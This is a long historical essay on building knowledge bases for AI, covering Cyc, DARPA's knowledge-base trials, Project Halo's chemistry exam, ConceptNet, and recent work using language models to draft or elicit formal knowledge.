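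Lenat had even proposed a suitable test, which was to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "the police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't determine which group is meant, and Lenat held that common sense would make the choice trivial. Researchers later assembled such pairs, called Winograd schemas after the designer of KRL, into public benchmarks. Liu found no published score for Cyc on any of these benchmarks.

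Lenat's defence was partly that Cycorp had customers. It had made a profit without taking on debt, it belonged mostly to its employees, and it saw no need to play what Lenat regarded as an academic game. A company can reasonably keep its methods secret, but outsiders then can't tell from its survival whether customers were paying for common sense.

### What the customers used

The best evidence that general knowledge helped comes from the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors used Cyc to find patients for research. They typed a description, such as patients who had a particular infection after a particular operation, and Cyc turned it into a database query with their help. In 2019 Lenat said that the project had needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the questions were already in the system. This kind of reuse had been promised in the 1985 paper.

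The 120,000 assertions far outnumber MYCIN's 500 rules. At 80 minutes each they would have taken 80 person-years, so most must have been simple. Lenat did not compare the project with a system built only for the clinic, so his account does not show whether starting from Cyc saved any labour. Former employees, writing anonymously online, said that much of Cyc's output in commercial projects came from algorithms that programmers had written for the job, and that a simpler database might often have done nearly as well. Liu treats these accounts as unverified. At a 2018 meeting of the field's pioneers, Lenat described Cycorp as "the last surviving large expert system company".

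Cyc never started to read on its own. In 2006, Cycorp staff tested a program that collected sentences from text and used Cyc to check them, but reviewers judged only about half of the results correct. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Marcus listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy system should have. They acknowledged that language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, often understood English better than Cyc did. They proposed that language models translate English into Cyc's notation and that Cyc check the models' claims.

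They wrote that games and language software had sped up entry, but that "each axiom is hand-checked for default correctness", as well as for generality and its place among the contexts. Cyc had 30 million assertions and still depended on people to approve each one. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues had argued that machines needed common sense before they could learn from text, but language models learned to read without a handwritten store of it.

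This counts against the expectation that knowledge acquisition would speed itself up within a few thousand person-years of work. It does not prove that a larger Cyc could never have learned to read. The builders kept changing their estimate of how much knowledge was enough, so failure at any particular size could not have refuted them.

Lenat died in August 2023. Cycorp continued to sell its technology to businesses but no longer offered a public version of Cyc, having withdrawn the free version in 2017 and the researchers' version in 2019. The company did not reply when Liu wrote, for the 2025 essay, to ask how many assertions Cyc now held, what a new one cost, who was in charge and whether anyone had tested Cyc on public benchmarks.

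## Project Halo and the DARPA trials of faster entry

Most figures for how fast people could add knowledge to Cyc came from its own builders. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, two sponsors paid for trials in which several teams worked on the same task to a deadline and had their results graded. DARPA's High-Performance Knowledge Bases programme cost $34 million over three years and ended in 1999. Its managers hoped builders could quickly assemble knowledge bases of about a million rules, axioms or frames, largely by reusing parts of older ones. Vulcan, the company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, began Project Halo in 2002 to find out whether teams could encode part of a science textbook well enough for a program to sit an exam on it.

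### A crisis in the Persian Gulf

DARPA's broadest task was crisis management. The evaluators invented a conflict between Saudi Arabia and Iran that ends with the Strait of Hormuz closed to shipping. A program had to answer an intelligence analyst's questions about it, such as whether Iran could close the strait and what it would risk by doing so. Months in advance, the teams had about 100 sample questions and the patterns that would generate the test questions. One pattern was for questions about the risks or rewards a country would face in taking an action, with lists of countries and actions to fill the gaps. The patterns allowed billions of questions, so the teams could not prepare every answer in advance.

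Two teams competed. Teknowledge, a software company, worked with Cycorp and used Cyc, which then held slightly under a million assertions about some 50,000 concepts. The contractor SAIC led a looser group of laboratories with their own knowledge bases and reasoning programs. They started from the programme's "upper ontology", a set of about 3,000 very general terms taken mostly from Cyc.

SRI International, a research institute in California, belonged to the SAIC team. Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues (2000), in *Ontology Construction Tool Kit*, printed many of the rules that SRI's engineers wrote. Two of those for questions about risk run, in plainer words:

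```
1  IF    an agent carries out a terrorist attack,
   THEN  the attack may cause a punishment, and
         the punishment is bad for that agent.
```

2  IF    one action may cause another, and
         the second is bad for whoever did the first,
   THEN  the second action is a risk of the first.
```

To answer what a country risks by carrying out a terrorist attack, the system uses rule 1 to find the punishment and rule 2 to label it a risk. Rule 2 also works for trade embargoes or naval blockades, once somebody has entered their possible effects.

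The engineers took rule 1 from the proceedings of a conference on terrorism in Paris, which urged governments to treat terrorist acts as serious crimes and sentence people accordingly. They turned this recommendation into a statement about what follows from an attack. Other rules came from short generalizations that the evaluators had written for the teams, for example that a country will use positive incentives to strengthen its relations with other countries.

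DARPA's organizers deliberately chose tasks that needed little or no access to military experts, so that developers would not be held up waiting for knowledge. The trial therefore left out most of the elicitation, which Feigenbaum had considered so difficult, and mainly tested how well teams could encode and repair knowledge that somebody had already put into words.

Teknowledge and Cycorp added about 8,000 concepts and 80,000 assertions to Cyc for the first year's questions about one invented crisis, though some came from collaborators or automated processes. These additions expanded what Cyc had kept from 13 years of work by about 8%.

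Cyc's general knowledge did make some entries unnecessary. In a related task about military engineering, the Teknowledge team wrote a single rule that you must control something to use it as a device. The rule covered both a bulldozer cutting into a river bank and a plough clearing mines, because Cyc already had a general category that included both kinds of event.

### Four days to repair

The test took place in June 1998. Each batch had roughly 110 questions, and the graders marked every answer from 0 to 3 for correctness, explanation, sources and the formal version of the question. They marked over 1,500 answers in all. After the first batch, the teams had four days to improve their systems before a retest on the same questions. The teams then received a new batch of similar questions, to test whether the improvements also helped with questions they had not seen.

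| Batch | Answered questions with full marks for correctness, approximately |
|---|---|
| Sample questions, available for months | 80% (Teknowledge), 70% (SAIC) |
| First new batch | 60% for both |
| Same batch after four days of repairs | 70% for both |
| Second new batch | 60% for both |

Four days of work raised accuracy by about ten percentage points on the questions the teams had seen, but the gain disappeared on new questions. The average score, which also reflected explanations and unanswered questions, held up better, with both teams doing about as well on the second, new batch as on the first batch after repairs. The repairs probably allowed the systems to attempt more questions or explain more answers without making their answers more likely to be right.

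The evaluators then changed the scenario and repeated the cycle, and this time Teknowledge led by about ten points. It had also answered more questions than SAIC throughout. This comparison is the closest the programme came to testing whether a large store of common sense helps, and it suggests that Cyc's main advantage was coverage. But the teams also had different inference engines and staff, and Cyc was much more mature than anything SAIC had.

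The evaluators also looked at each answer's lowest mark on the four criteria, because an analyst might well reject an answer with a bad explanation or no source. The marks look worse by this standard, and neither system did very well, although Teknowledge's answers had a lowest mark of 2 or 3 about twice as often as SAIC's.

Systems lost marks through translation as well as missing knowledge. The questions arrived in English and had to be translated into a formal notation before the inference engine could start, so a system with the right rules could still fail if the translation slightly changed a question's meaning. Teknowledge's program translated every question automatically, but in later batches its engineers made small corrections that affected the scores. SAIC translated nearly all of its questions by hand.

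### Convoys and broken bridges

The programs had other limits on the battlefield tasks. In one task, they received four days of simulated radar data, with nearly 1.8 million reports on 1,848 military and 7,666 civilian vehicles. They had to find the convoys and the military sites and work out what each site was for. Three groups detected between 64% and 85% of the 726 convoys. The programs detected about 40% to 60% of the sites but identified the type correctly, or nearly so, for only 10% to 15%.

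Those last figures are a little unfair, since no group tried to identify every type of site. But the University of Massachusetts looked for only three types and found no more than 39% of those sites. SRI tried several statistical methods, and its accuracy stayed in the low 30s. The organizers thought the simulator had probably produced movements too random to reveal what a site was for. If so, faster entry of rules would not have helped. No human analyst attempted the task, so nobody knows how well an expert would have done.

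The other task was about targets for air strikes. Bombing a bridge achieves little if the enemy can ford the river nearby, so a program had to work out how an enemy would repair or bypass the damage, with what equipment and in how many hours. Four groups entered. Most of the knowledge came from US Army field manuals, supplemented by meetings with an Army engineer.

George Mason University used a learning program, Disciple. An expert gives Disciple a worked example, such as a plan for crossing a damaged bridge, and helps it find out why each step suits the situation. Disciple then forms a general rule from the example and the explanation. In two weeks of the trial, its knowledge base grew from 11,841 to 20,324 statements, each linking two things, such as a bridge and its length. The George Mason team added 787 statements a day, the fastest rate in the programme's first year. The share of problems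 Disciple attempted rose from 47.5% to 80%, and its answers were almost as accurate as before.

The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute attempted every problem and made more mistakes. The evaluators judged that both groups' systems performed at an expert level. The institute's researchers doubted that coverage could keep growing with so little effort, because entries interact. Once a knowledge base includes mine clearing, for example, the best way to ford a river may change, since the banks might be mined. Digital's engineers had the same problem with XCON, and a trial of a few weeks was too short to show how serious it would become here.

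None of these groups built the same knowledge base again without its tools, so their speeds don't show how much the tools contributed. *Deriving Expectations to Guide Knowledge Base Creation* (Kim and Gil, 1999) does measure a saving, describing a tool that cut acquisition time by about 30% in preliminary tests. The tool looks for missing pieces in a knowledge base and works out how its parts depend on one another, much as TEIRESIAS had done for MYCIN's rules, but from an earlier stage of construction. The saving is useful, but it would not have changed what a project on Cyc's scale could attempt.

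### How much of the old knowledge fitted

The programme's central idea was reuse. Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues studied it in the first year in *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?* (1999). They defined the rate of reuse as *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of terms a task needs and *k* is the number of those terms already in an existing knowledge base. They found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others.

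For example, SRI's rules about risk used five relations: one event causes another, an action may cause another, an action may prevent another, somebody benefits, and somebody suffers. The upper ontology had the first and the last two, so the rate of reuse was 0.6.

For SRI's knowledge base as a whole, the rate was much lower:

| Existing store of knowledge | Overall reuse in building the second year's knowledge base |
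|---|---|
| Upper ontology, mostly from Cyc | 16% |
| Knowledge base from the end of the first year | 21% |
| Knowledge base from just before the second year's tests | 62% |

In the accompanying discussion, Chaudhri and colleagues gave higher round figures for the last two rows, 35% and 80%. Only the first row concerns knowledge from outside the project. The last row mostly reflects SRI's preparation for the test, and the teams already knew many of the second year's questions from the first year.

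The upper ontology had every term SRI needed to describe time and paths, such as pipelines. Its spatial terms included "borders with" but not "eastern". It had many of the categories needed to describe the interests and actions of governments, and SRI had to define the rest. Reuse was highest for knowledge common to nearly every subject, as Lenat had predicted, but that knowledge was a small part of what a question about Gulf politics required.

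A rate of 16% doesn't mean that reuse saved 16% of the work. Deciding how to represent time is hard, and a team that gets it wrong may have to redo a great deal, whereas adding "ballistic missile" as a kind of weapon takes moments. The 16% may therefore have been worth more than it sounds. On the other hand, reuse took work of its own, which Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues (2000), in *Using Prior Knowledge*, divided into five steps:

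1. **Translation.** The engineers converted Cyc's notation into their own. This took little effort.
2. **Comprehension.** They had to learn how somebody else had organized the world, with the help of a graphical browser and extensive documentation.
3. **Slicing.** They took only the part they needed. A program started from a list of useful terms and added whatever those terms depended on, such as the broader categories above them.
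4. **Reformulation.** They changed some representations to suit their inference engine. In Cyc's version, "mother" was a relation that might link a person to any number of others. SRI's engine could reason differently with a function, which gives each person exactly one mother.
5. **Merging.** They combined their work with knowledge bases from other laboratories. SRI and a Stanford group had both described one party supporting another's action, but in incompatible ways, and had to hold a meeting to settle it.

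Slicing greatly reduced what the engineers had to read. The upper ontology had 16,434 axioms, while SRI's first slice had 446 and its final one 2,544. The engineers could ignore the other axioms and did not have to agree with them.

Knowledge engineers' preferences were also an obstacle to reuse. Chaudhri and colleagues observed that engineers prefer their own representations to other people's, even when the difference contributes nothing to the system. Programmers routinely use software without seeing its internal workings, but nobody had found a way to package knowledge so that it could be used the same way. *An Experiment in Ontology Reuse* also described importing other people's components as challenging, with few published examples.

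The upper ontology contained no IF-THEN rules, so it gave SRI little more than vocabulary. SRI's results are therefore weak evidence about whether Cyc's common-sense rules would have carried over to a new subject. Teknowledge's rule about controlling a device is a better example of such reuse, but it is only one example.

### Rules from a single line

SRI's engineers wrote the remaining knowledge themselves, and they looked for ways to let people with little training in logic help. They noticed that many questions from the same pattern needed the same reasoning. So they worked out a few cases in full, found the shape the rules had in common, and turned it into a template. A helper then had only to enter a line such as this one, slightly simplified:

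```
open markets  -  imposing sanctions  -  country
```

A program writes two rules from that line. The first infers that a country imposing sanctions has an interest in open markets, which the sanctions may help. The second infers the sanctions from the interest. Once the engineers had tested one case with the inference engine, further lines needed no debugging.

This is close to what OPAL's forms did for cancer treatment plans, and it has the same limit. SRI's engineers listed ten sample questions from one pattern, all asking what typically lies behind a decision, and the template could answer six. Of the other four, one asked about a military capability and another depended on the economics of a particular pipeline.

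The template also hid a logical shortcut. Read literally, the second rule means that a country with an interest in open markets does impose sanctions, not that it might. This would do little harm in a program that only lists what countries typically do. But if someone later reused the rule in a program that reasons about what a particular country has done, it would produce false conclusions, and the helper who typed it would have no way of knowing.

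Even so, SRI's knowledge base grew quickly, from about 3,000 axioms just before the 1998 tests to 7,000 at the end of them and 30,000 by the end of the project. Encoding was not especially slow when skilled engineers had written sources and a fixed set of question patterns.

### Seventy pages of chemistry

Vulcan chose a school examination partly because the crisis questions had no agreed standard for a good answer. It wanted to eventually build a "Digital Aristotle", a program that would hold much of the world's scientific knowledge, tutor students and help researchers outside their own fields. The Halo pilot tested whether existing methods could support anything like it.

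Three teams took part: SRI with Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin, Cycorp, and the company Ontoprise. Each had four months to encode about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The pages covered calculations with chemical formulas, reactions in water and chemical equilibrium, and contained nearly 100 distinct laws. The teams' systems would then answer unseen questions at the level of Advanced Placement chemistry, a course that American students can take at school for college credit. Vulcan privately expected the task to be hard enough to expose the technology's weaknesses.

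Ontoprise's system answered a slightly shorter version of this question. A solution contains 0.2 moles per litre of an acid and has a pH of 3. What is the acid's dissociation constant, which measures how readily it splits up in water?

1. The pH gives the concentration of hydrogen ions. A pH of 3 means 10⁻³, or 0.001 moles per litre.
2. Each molecule of this kind of acid that splits produces one hydrogen ion and one negative ion, so the negative ions also have a concentration of 0.001.
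3. The constant is the product of the two concentrations divided by the concentration of the acid: 0.001 × 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.000005.

One rule contained the formula, and the inference engine filled in the numbers. To justify the answer in English, Ontoprise's engineers had to write a second rule, with a sentence to print whenever the engine used the first. In all, they wrote 345 axioms for answering questions and 138 rules for explaining the answers.

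Cyc could already turn any step of its reasoning into English, but this became a handicap because its explanations included every piece of arithmetic. The graders complained that the explanations were "not well focused" even when they found no error. When working on explanations, Cycorp's engineers spent much of their effort trying to make Cyc leave out detail.

The teams encoded the text in different ways. Ontoprise started from scratch and encoded the text before looking at the 50 sample questions Vulcan had provided. Its first attempt covered about 30% of them, and its engineers improved the knowledge base until it covered about 70%. SRI worked backwards from the questions to the knowledge each one needed, and found that 50 questions already required a substantial part of the syllabus. Cycorp began with the text, then had to rework much of what it had encoded when it turned to the questions.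 Its engineers partly blamed the textbook, which taught by example and in uneven depth.

On the real examination, the three knowledge bases answered between 30% and 50% of the questions correctly, which was comparable to the median human candidate and much better than Vulcan had expected. These scores were well below the 70% coverage Ontoprise had reached on the sample questions. Coverage and examination marks measure slightly different things, but the gap resembles the one in DARPA's crisis tests, where repairs worked best on the questions that had prompted them.

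### What a page cost

People who cite the Halo pilot usually mention its cost of about $10,000 a page. *Knowledge Representation in Practice*, a set of slides about the project, gives this as an order-of-magnitude figure for each team. At that rate, 70 pages cost each team about $700,000. Ontoprise's knowledge base had about 1,150 entries (concepts, individual substances, relations, axioms and explanation rules), so each entry cost roughly $600. Cyc's assertions had cost about $40 each by then.

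The comparison makes Cyc look better than it should, since many of its assertions were simple and a chemical law can take days to get right. The Halo figure probably also includes the cost of learning the subject, testing and producing explanations. It is still more informative than most figures in this field, because it refers to a fixed piece of text and a system tested on it. Mark Greaves, who came to the project from DARPA in 2005, described the cost as one of the pilot's two big shortcomings in Xconomy's *Vulcan's "Digital Aristotle" Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions*.

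Before the examination, the teams and Vulcan agreed on a common list of failure types so that they could compare their errors. According to *Knowledge Representation in Practice*, they attributed most of the failures to modelling errors, in which the contractors' engineers encoded parts of the subject wrongly because they didn't know enough chemistry.

Project Halo is good evidence that the difficulty lay in needing people who understood both chemistry and the formal notation. The knowledge was already in print, so nobody had to draw it out of an expert. The three teams used different notations and engines and still finished within 20 percentage points of one another, so neither choice seems to have been decisive. Ontoprise and Cycorp relied on engineers who learned the chemistry as they went along. SRI hired four chemists, who reduced the 70 textbook pages to a 35-page summary of terms and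 laws, and its engineers encoded about 150 laws and 65 terms from that. Buchanan and Shortliffe had described the same gap between engineer and expert in the 1970s, and it remained even when the knowledge came from a textbook.

### Scientists at the keyboard

The obvious remedy was for scientists to enter the knowledge themselves. DARPA was already trying this in its Rapid Knowledge Formation programme of the early 2000s, in which biologists encoded textbook material without writing logic. Some used SHAKEN, a tool in which the user builds a diagram from ready-made general components, and others used a tool based on Cyc.

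The ready-made components took the most work. SRI's group spent several years building a library of generic events, things and roles, with rules for reasoning about each. In the Halo pilot, the group reused its treatment of quantities and units, so that a question in one unit could match a law stated in another. An expert who uses such a library relies on general concepts that engineers have already settled.

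Project Halo took the same direction after the pilot. *Project Halo Update* (2010) describes AURA, a system in which experts in physics, chemistry and biology write the knowledge base and a different group of users asks it new questions. Using separate groups makes the test harder and more realistic, because people who did not build the knowledge base cannot phrase their questions to suit it. AURA also covered physics, which Vulcan had rejected for the pilot because so many physics problems depend on diagrams. Later work concentrated on biology and led to an electronic textbook that could answer students' questions from a knowledge base.

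A textbook is a good place to start because its authors have already chosen the important material, put it in order and removed most of the disagreements. Vulcan had also picked pages that were reasonably self-contained and required no reasoning about uncertainty. The full book had more than 650 pages, and encoding all of it at the pilot's rate would cost each team over $6 million.

Research literature is far larger. In 2004 MEDLINE, an archive of medical publications, held over 12 million items and gained about 2,000 a day. If each new item contained a single page worth encoding, encoding those pages at the pilot's rate would cost $20 million a day, not counting corrections to old entries.

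## Open Mind Common Sense, text and language models as sources

Project Halo cost so much partly because it needed people who understood both chemistry and formal notation. Everyday knowledge doesn't require subject experts, since every adult has it. In 2000 Push Singh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to avoid formal notation as well with Open Mind Common Sense, a website where anyone could type in what they knew about the world in English. *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* (Singh, 2002) presented plain language as the project's alternative to formal logic.

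### Sentences from the public

The Open Mind Common Sense site offered 30 activities, each meant to collect a different kind of knowledge. In many, volunteers completed a sentence such as "A knife is used for ..." or "The effect of eating food is ...". Others asked for short statements or for stories about ordinary activities. Liu and Singh (2004) reported in *ConceptNet* that over 14,000 people had contributed more than 700,000 sentences in four years, an average of about 50 each. Cyc's staff had needed almost 20 years to reach 1.6 million assertions.

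Volunteers were fast because they didn't have to choose a precise meaning for each statement, the step that had slowed Cyc's builders. Anyone could type "Grebes have small wings" in a few seconds. Cyc's builders had found six things this might mean and had to choose one before they could enter it. A program that uses the English sentence later has to work out which meaning was intended or ignore the differences.

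Volunteers also didn't always supply the kind of knowledge the site was meant to collect. In an early evaluation, Singh's group judged about 47% of the statements to be general knowledge, such as that dew is wet, and 16% to be specific facts, such as that Eritrea is part of Africa. Over a third were neither. Encyclopedias already contain facts like the one about Eritrea, so perhaps half of the collection was the unwritten knowledge that Cyc's builders were trying to record.

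### From sentences to ConceptNet

To make the sentences usable by a program, the group turned them into ConceptNet, a network of short English phrases joined by labelled links. Software did this in three stages:

1. **Extraction.** About 50 patterns match the site's sentence templates. "The effect of falling off a bike is you get hurt" becomes a link labelled EffectOf, from "fall off bicycle" to "get hurt".
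2. **Normalisation.** The software corrects spelling, drops words such as "the", and reduces "apples" to "apple" and "was" to "be", so that different volunteers' phrases coincide.
3. **Filling gaps.** It merges duplicates and records how many times people entered each one. It also generalises. If apples, bananas and peaches are fruits and all three are sweet, it adds that fruit is sweet.

The first example of common sense in Liu and Singh's paper is that a lemon is sour. They accepted that such statements have exceptions, as the builders of frame systems had, because everyday knowledge mostly describes typical cases. ConceptNet gives less weight to statements the software inferred than to those people typed.

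The result had 1.6 million links among 300,000 phrases. About 1.25 million of the links record only that two ideas go together, such as bad breath and mint. Of the remaining 400,000 or so, 17,000 concern effects. The total therefore overstates how well the result matches Cyc, and Liu and Singh themselves warned that counts in such different notations are a poor basis for comparison.

Programs use the network by starting from a phrase and following links outward, favouring phrases that many strong paths reach. One student project, a phrasebook for travellers, took the word "restaurant" and returned phrases about ordering food, waiters and menus, with translations. Undergraduates could build applications like this within a semester, whereas using Cyc on ordinary text meant first translating it into Cyc's logic. *Beating Common Sense*, a survey of such applications, argues that they can tolerate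 errors because they only make suggestions; a traveller, for example, can ignore an irrelevant phrase.

The same looseness rules out careful reasoning. ConceptNet did not distinguish between senses of a word, so it used the same phrase for the chips in a lunch and the chips in a computer. A link between two phrases also cannot express a rule like the one SRI wrote for the crisis questions, in which the second action must be bad for whoever did the first, because that rule has to keep track of one person across two events. Plain-language entry therefore quickly produced a lot of material suited to uses in which a wrong association does little harm.

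### What a statement costs

Volunteers also built collections in more formal notations. Freebase, which Google bought in 2010, kept its categories simple so that newcomers could contribute. Wikidata, launched in 2012, accepts volunteers' entries and imports whole datasets, such as library catalogues. DBpedia, released in 2007, uses software to convert the fact boxes on Wikipedia pages into formal statements. Provo (2022), in *Semantic Encyclopedias and Boolean Dreams*, traces part of this work to R. V. Guha, who had helped lead Cyc and later helped design the simple three-part notation that many such collections use. In a 2013 talk, Guha contrasted these collections with Cyc, whose builders had expected it to "wake up" and had not tried to attract many contributors.

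In *How much is a triple?*, Paulheim (2018) estimated the cost per statement under each approach. A triple is a three-part statement, such as "Paris – capital of – France".

| Collection | Who or what produced the statements | Estimated cost per statement | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Paid staff | $5.71 | Total spending of $120 million, divided by 21 million assertions |
| Freebase | Volunteers | $2.25 | Time volunteers take to write a sentence of Wikipedia, at the US minimum wage |
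| DBpedia and similar collections | Extraction software | About 1 to 15 cents | Length of the software, converted into programmers' time and pay |

Only the first row uses actual spending. The Freebase figure implies about 19 minutes of work per statement at $7.25 an hour, which seems far too long for entering somebody's place of birth. The last row omits the labour of writing the Wikipedia articles that DBpedia's software converted. The statements also differ in difficulty. A rule about why people pass on news of the famous takes much more thought than a birthplace, and one of Ontoprise's chemistry entries for Project Halo cost roughly $600. Still, these problems are too small to explain the gap between costs of dollars and costs of cents per statement. By the 2010s, acquiring simple facts already published in a regular form was no longer a bottleneck.

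### Knowledge that nobody entered

Common sense was harder to extract because, as Cyc's builders had found, writers usually leave it out. By 2005, researchers had noticed that people writing ordinary web pages sometimes state it unintentionally, and had proposed searching the web for such sentences. But a search can find only what somebody has written.

Language models get around this because they can learn a fact without finding it stated anywhere. Training repeatedly gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word, and adjusts billions of numbers inside it to make the right word more likely. If a story mentions that somebody dropped a glass, the next sentence may be about sweeping up, cut fingers or an angry host. None of these states that dropped glasses tend to break, but a model that predicts them well must have learned something equivalent. Nobody chooses the model's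 concepts in advance, whereas chemists had to choose them for Meta-DENDRAL.

Models trained this way can solve Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles meant to test common sense. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, acknowledge that programs now do well on these puzzles without any explicit store of common-sense knowledge. By 2026 language models could also reliably choose the intended sense of a word. Coppola (2026), in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*, measured 95% accuracy on a related problem, deciding which part of a sentence a phrase belongs to. In "she ate the pasta with a fork", the fork goes with the eating, while in "she ate the pasta with a sauce", the sauce goes with the pasta. The sentences differ only in their last word, so the answer comes from knowing about forks and sauces.

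Errors are still easier to trace and correct in a knowledge base than in a language model. When MYCIN identified the wrong bacterium, Davis could display the rule responsible and add another to correct it. A language model has no such rule to display. Chaudhri and colleagues note that its knowledge is mostly implicit, and that researchers have found it hard to guarantee when the model will apply that knowledge. Some researchers have therefore tried using models to write knowledge bases that people can inspect.

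### Prolog written by a language model

Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, built a system around Prolog, a programming language made of facts and rules. The user supplies a topic, such as Plato. The program queries a language model for related concepts and the relations between them, writes each relation as a Prolog fact, and repeats the query for each new concept. The user limits how many concepts it collects at each step and how many steps it takes.

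The researchers generated knowledge bases of nearly 300 lines each on 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy, such as Franz Kafka and the Cold War. They checked ten random lines from each against encyclopedias and academic sources. Two of the 250 lines from Claude Sonnet 3.7 were wrong: a malformed date for Thomas Aquinas and a relation that referred back to itself. GPT-4.1 made one error in 250. Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

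The researchers also tried to automate the checking by comparing 76 facts about four topics with Wikidata. Only 36 matched. Another 26 appeared to contradict Wikidata, but 24 of those came from faults in the comparison. For example, the software looked up "Hamlet" and found the 1948 film instead of Shakespeare's play. Thirteen facts were missing from Wikidata. After the corrections, 60 of the 62 facts that could be compared were right.

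These results show that a language model can write accurate facts about famous subjects, which its training text covers heavily, but not that the facts are complete or useful for solving a problem. The researchers confirmed that 25 further knowledge bases loaded and answered a trivial query, which tests spelling and punctuation more than knowledge. Each fact also links only two things, as in ConceptNet. MYCIN's Rule 85 has four conditions and a certainty, and the experiment didn't test whether a model could write a few hundred such rules that work together.

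Coppola uses a richer notation, with rules that hold "always", "usually" or "sometimes". Coppola thinks the older formal approaches to language had sound representations but failed because they needed too much human labour. A language model can now do that labour if people can correct its drafts faster than they could write their own. In the paper's experiments, a model resolves the ambiguities in a sentence, and a grammar of fixed rules then translates the result into logic. Coppola also had a language model draft the grammar's rules, then tested and refined them. The grammar translated all 33 test sentences correctly. When a model had to produce the full grammatical structure by itself, it linked only 12.4% of words correctly.

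That last figure probably depends on the model and the format it had to follow, since Garrido-Merchán and Puente's models wrote valid Prolog without difficulty. Thirty-three sentences are far too few to show that the notation would hold up. KRL's faults appeared in small projects, but Cyc's builders used frames for years before they had to replace them.

### A model that questions the expert

In *Elenchus*, Allen (2026) uses a language model as the questioner and a human expert as the source of knowledge. The expert states a position on a subject. The model looks for conflicts and gaps in these statements and raises them one at a time. The expert can withdraw a statement, refine it, or reject the objection. The system records an implication only when the expert accepts that holding one statement while denying another would be inconsistent.

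Allen tried this on part of PROV-O, a standard for recording where data came from. The expert had co-edited the standard. From 350 words of it, the model extracted ten statements, including that an activity occurs over time. It then generated seven challenges, including whether something instantaneous could count as an activity. The expert answered that activities have duration and that instantaneous things are events, and the system recorded that the first statement implies the second. The session ended with 19 statements and nine implications.

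Six of the seven challenges matched issues that the standard's designers had argued about, according to a later history based on 8,820 emails and the records of 152 teleconferences. This is a good sign, but the standard and much of the debate are public, so the model may have been trained on them. The expert also already knew the answers. Allen acknowledges that the study tested whether the method could organize what an expert knows, and that finding something new would need a different test. The study included no comparison with a human interviewer.

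The method suits what Compton and Jansen found in the thyroid laboratory, where the reasons experts gave depended on the alternative they had in mind, because each challenge supplies an alternative. But a conflict is not recorded if it is detected by neither the model nor the expert.

The recorded implications are also hard for an inference engine to use, though they are a useful record of what the expert meant. Allen's logic lets each one apply only to the exact statements the expert accepted, so adding another premise, even an irrelevant one, blocks the conclusion. Two implications don't combine into a third either. Allen checked these properties with an automated reasoner and matched them to features of the standard's design, such as its separation of core terms from optional ones. However, any nine implications entered this way would behave similarly, so the match is weak evidence that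 the dialogue captured the designers' reasons.

### Interviews for training data

Elicitation has also returned as a way to produce training data for language models. After a model's main training on text, developers train it further on selected examples, but examples of an expert reasoning step by step are scarce. Zou and Xu (2026), in *BC Protocol*, blame what psychologists call the expert blind spot, saying that experts writing alone skip the steps they find obvious and produce polished conclusions. Feigenbaum made much the same complaint about tacit knowledge in 1977.

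Their remedy is to pair an expert with a knowledge engineer and record them talking. They cite the interview methods of the 1980s as precursors, but engineers then had to reduce what they heard to IF-THEN rules. Here the transcript is edited into samples of reasoning in ordinary language, with an hour of conversation yielding 10 to 20 samples. A language model can train on the expert's own words, so no one has to encode them as rules.

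To test the method, Zou and Xu compared 20 samples from their conversations about narrative fiction with 20 that the same expert wrote alone. Three language models scored every sample on five qualities without being told its source. The conversations averaged 4.80 for how natural the reasoning seemed, against 1.30 for the solo writing. The solo samples were denser in information. The conversations scored slightly higher on completeness and on considering alternatives, but these differences were too small to be conclusive with so few samples.

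Zou and Xu were themselves the engineer and the expert, and it isn't surprising that an edited conversation reads more like live thought than an essay does. The scores don't measure whether a model trained on the conversations would reason better, which is what a developer would pay for. The study is better evidence of demand, since it shows people again interviewing experts to find out what they leave unsaid, nearly 50 years after Feigenbaum described the knowledge engineer's job.

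### What people still check

Language models now write formal statements so cheaply that checking them accounts for most of the cost. At the prices Garrido-Merchán and Puente quote, a run that produces about 25,000 facts would cost roughly $48, or a fifth of a cent per fact. (Their table gives $10.50, which doesn't follow from those prices.) If a person took one minute to check each fact, the checking would take over 400 hours and cost about $3,000 even at the minimum wage.

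Checking a sample is much faster, but it only estimates the error rate. If 0.8% of the lines were wrong, as in the Claude sample, the 25,000 facts would include about 200 errors, and the sample would not show where most of them were. This wouldn't matter for a travel phrasebook, but for a medical program somebody would have to read every line or, as PEIRS's pathologist did, wait for a case to expose the mistake.

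People also still decide what a knowledge base should contain. One example from Chaudhri and colleagues is testing whether cars meet emission standards. Cars produce plenty of sensor data, most of it irrelevant, and a person has to pick out the part that bears on the rules. Another of their examples is a search engine that must connect a novel with its screenplay, the film and later releases in other languages. Someone has to design categories that distinguish these and still link them. Buchanan and Shortliffe considered this work of choosing concepts the hardest part of acquisition.

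Chaudhri and colleagues recommend that people supply source documents and say what the system is for, and that software draft the formal version. People then try test cases while the software reports inconsistencies and suggests repairs. This resembles the loop MYCIN's group used, except that the software does much of what the engineer did between cases.

### The case for a new shared store

That paper came out of a 2025 workshop of more than 50 researchers. Its first author, Vinay Chaudhri, had worked on SRI's knowledge base for the DARPA crisis tests. The participants largely agreed that AI still needs a large, carefully checked store of knowledge, for reasons that do not depend on gaps in language models' knowledge.

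A program that calculates income tax has to apply the actual rules and show which ones it used, and a program that detects false claims needs something reliable to compare them with. A shared collection of knowledge would also reduce duplication in robotics, where researchers currently write their own everyday knowledge for each project. Existing public collections don't meet these needs because most hold only simple three-part statements. In biomedicine, for example, a drug may raise or lower the activity of a gene depending on the circumstances, which is awkward to record in three parts. Cyc can express such things, but outsiders have little access to it.

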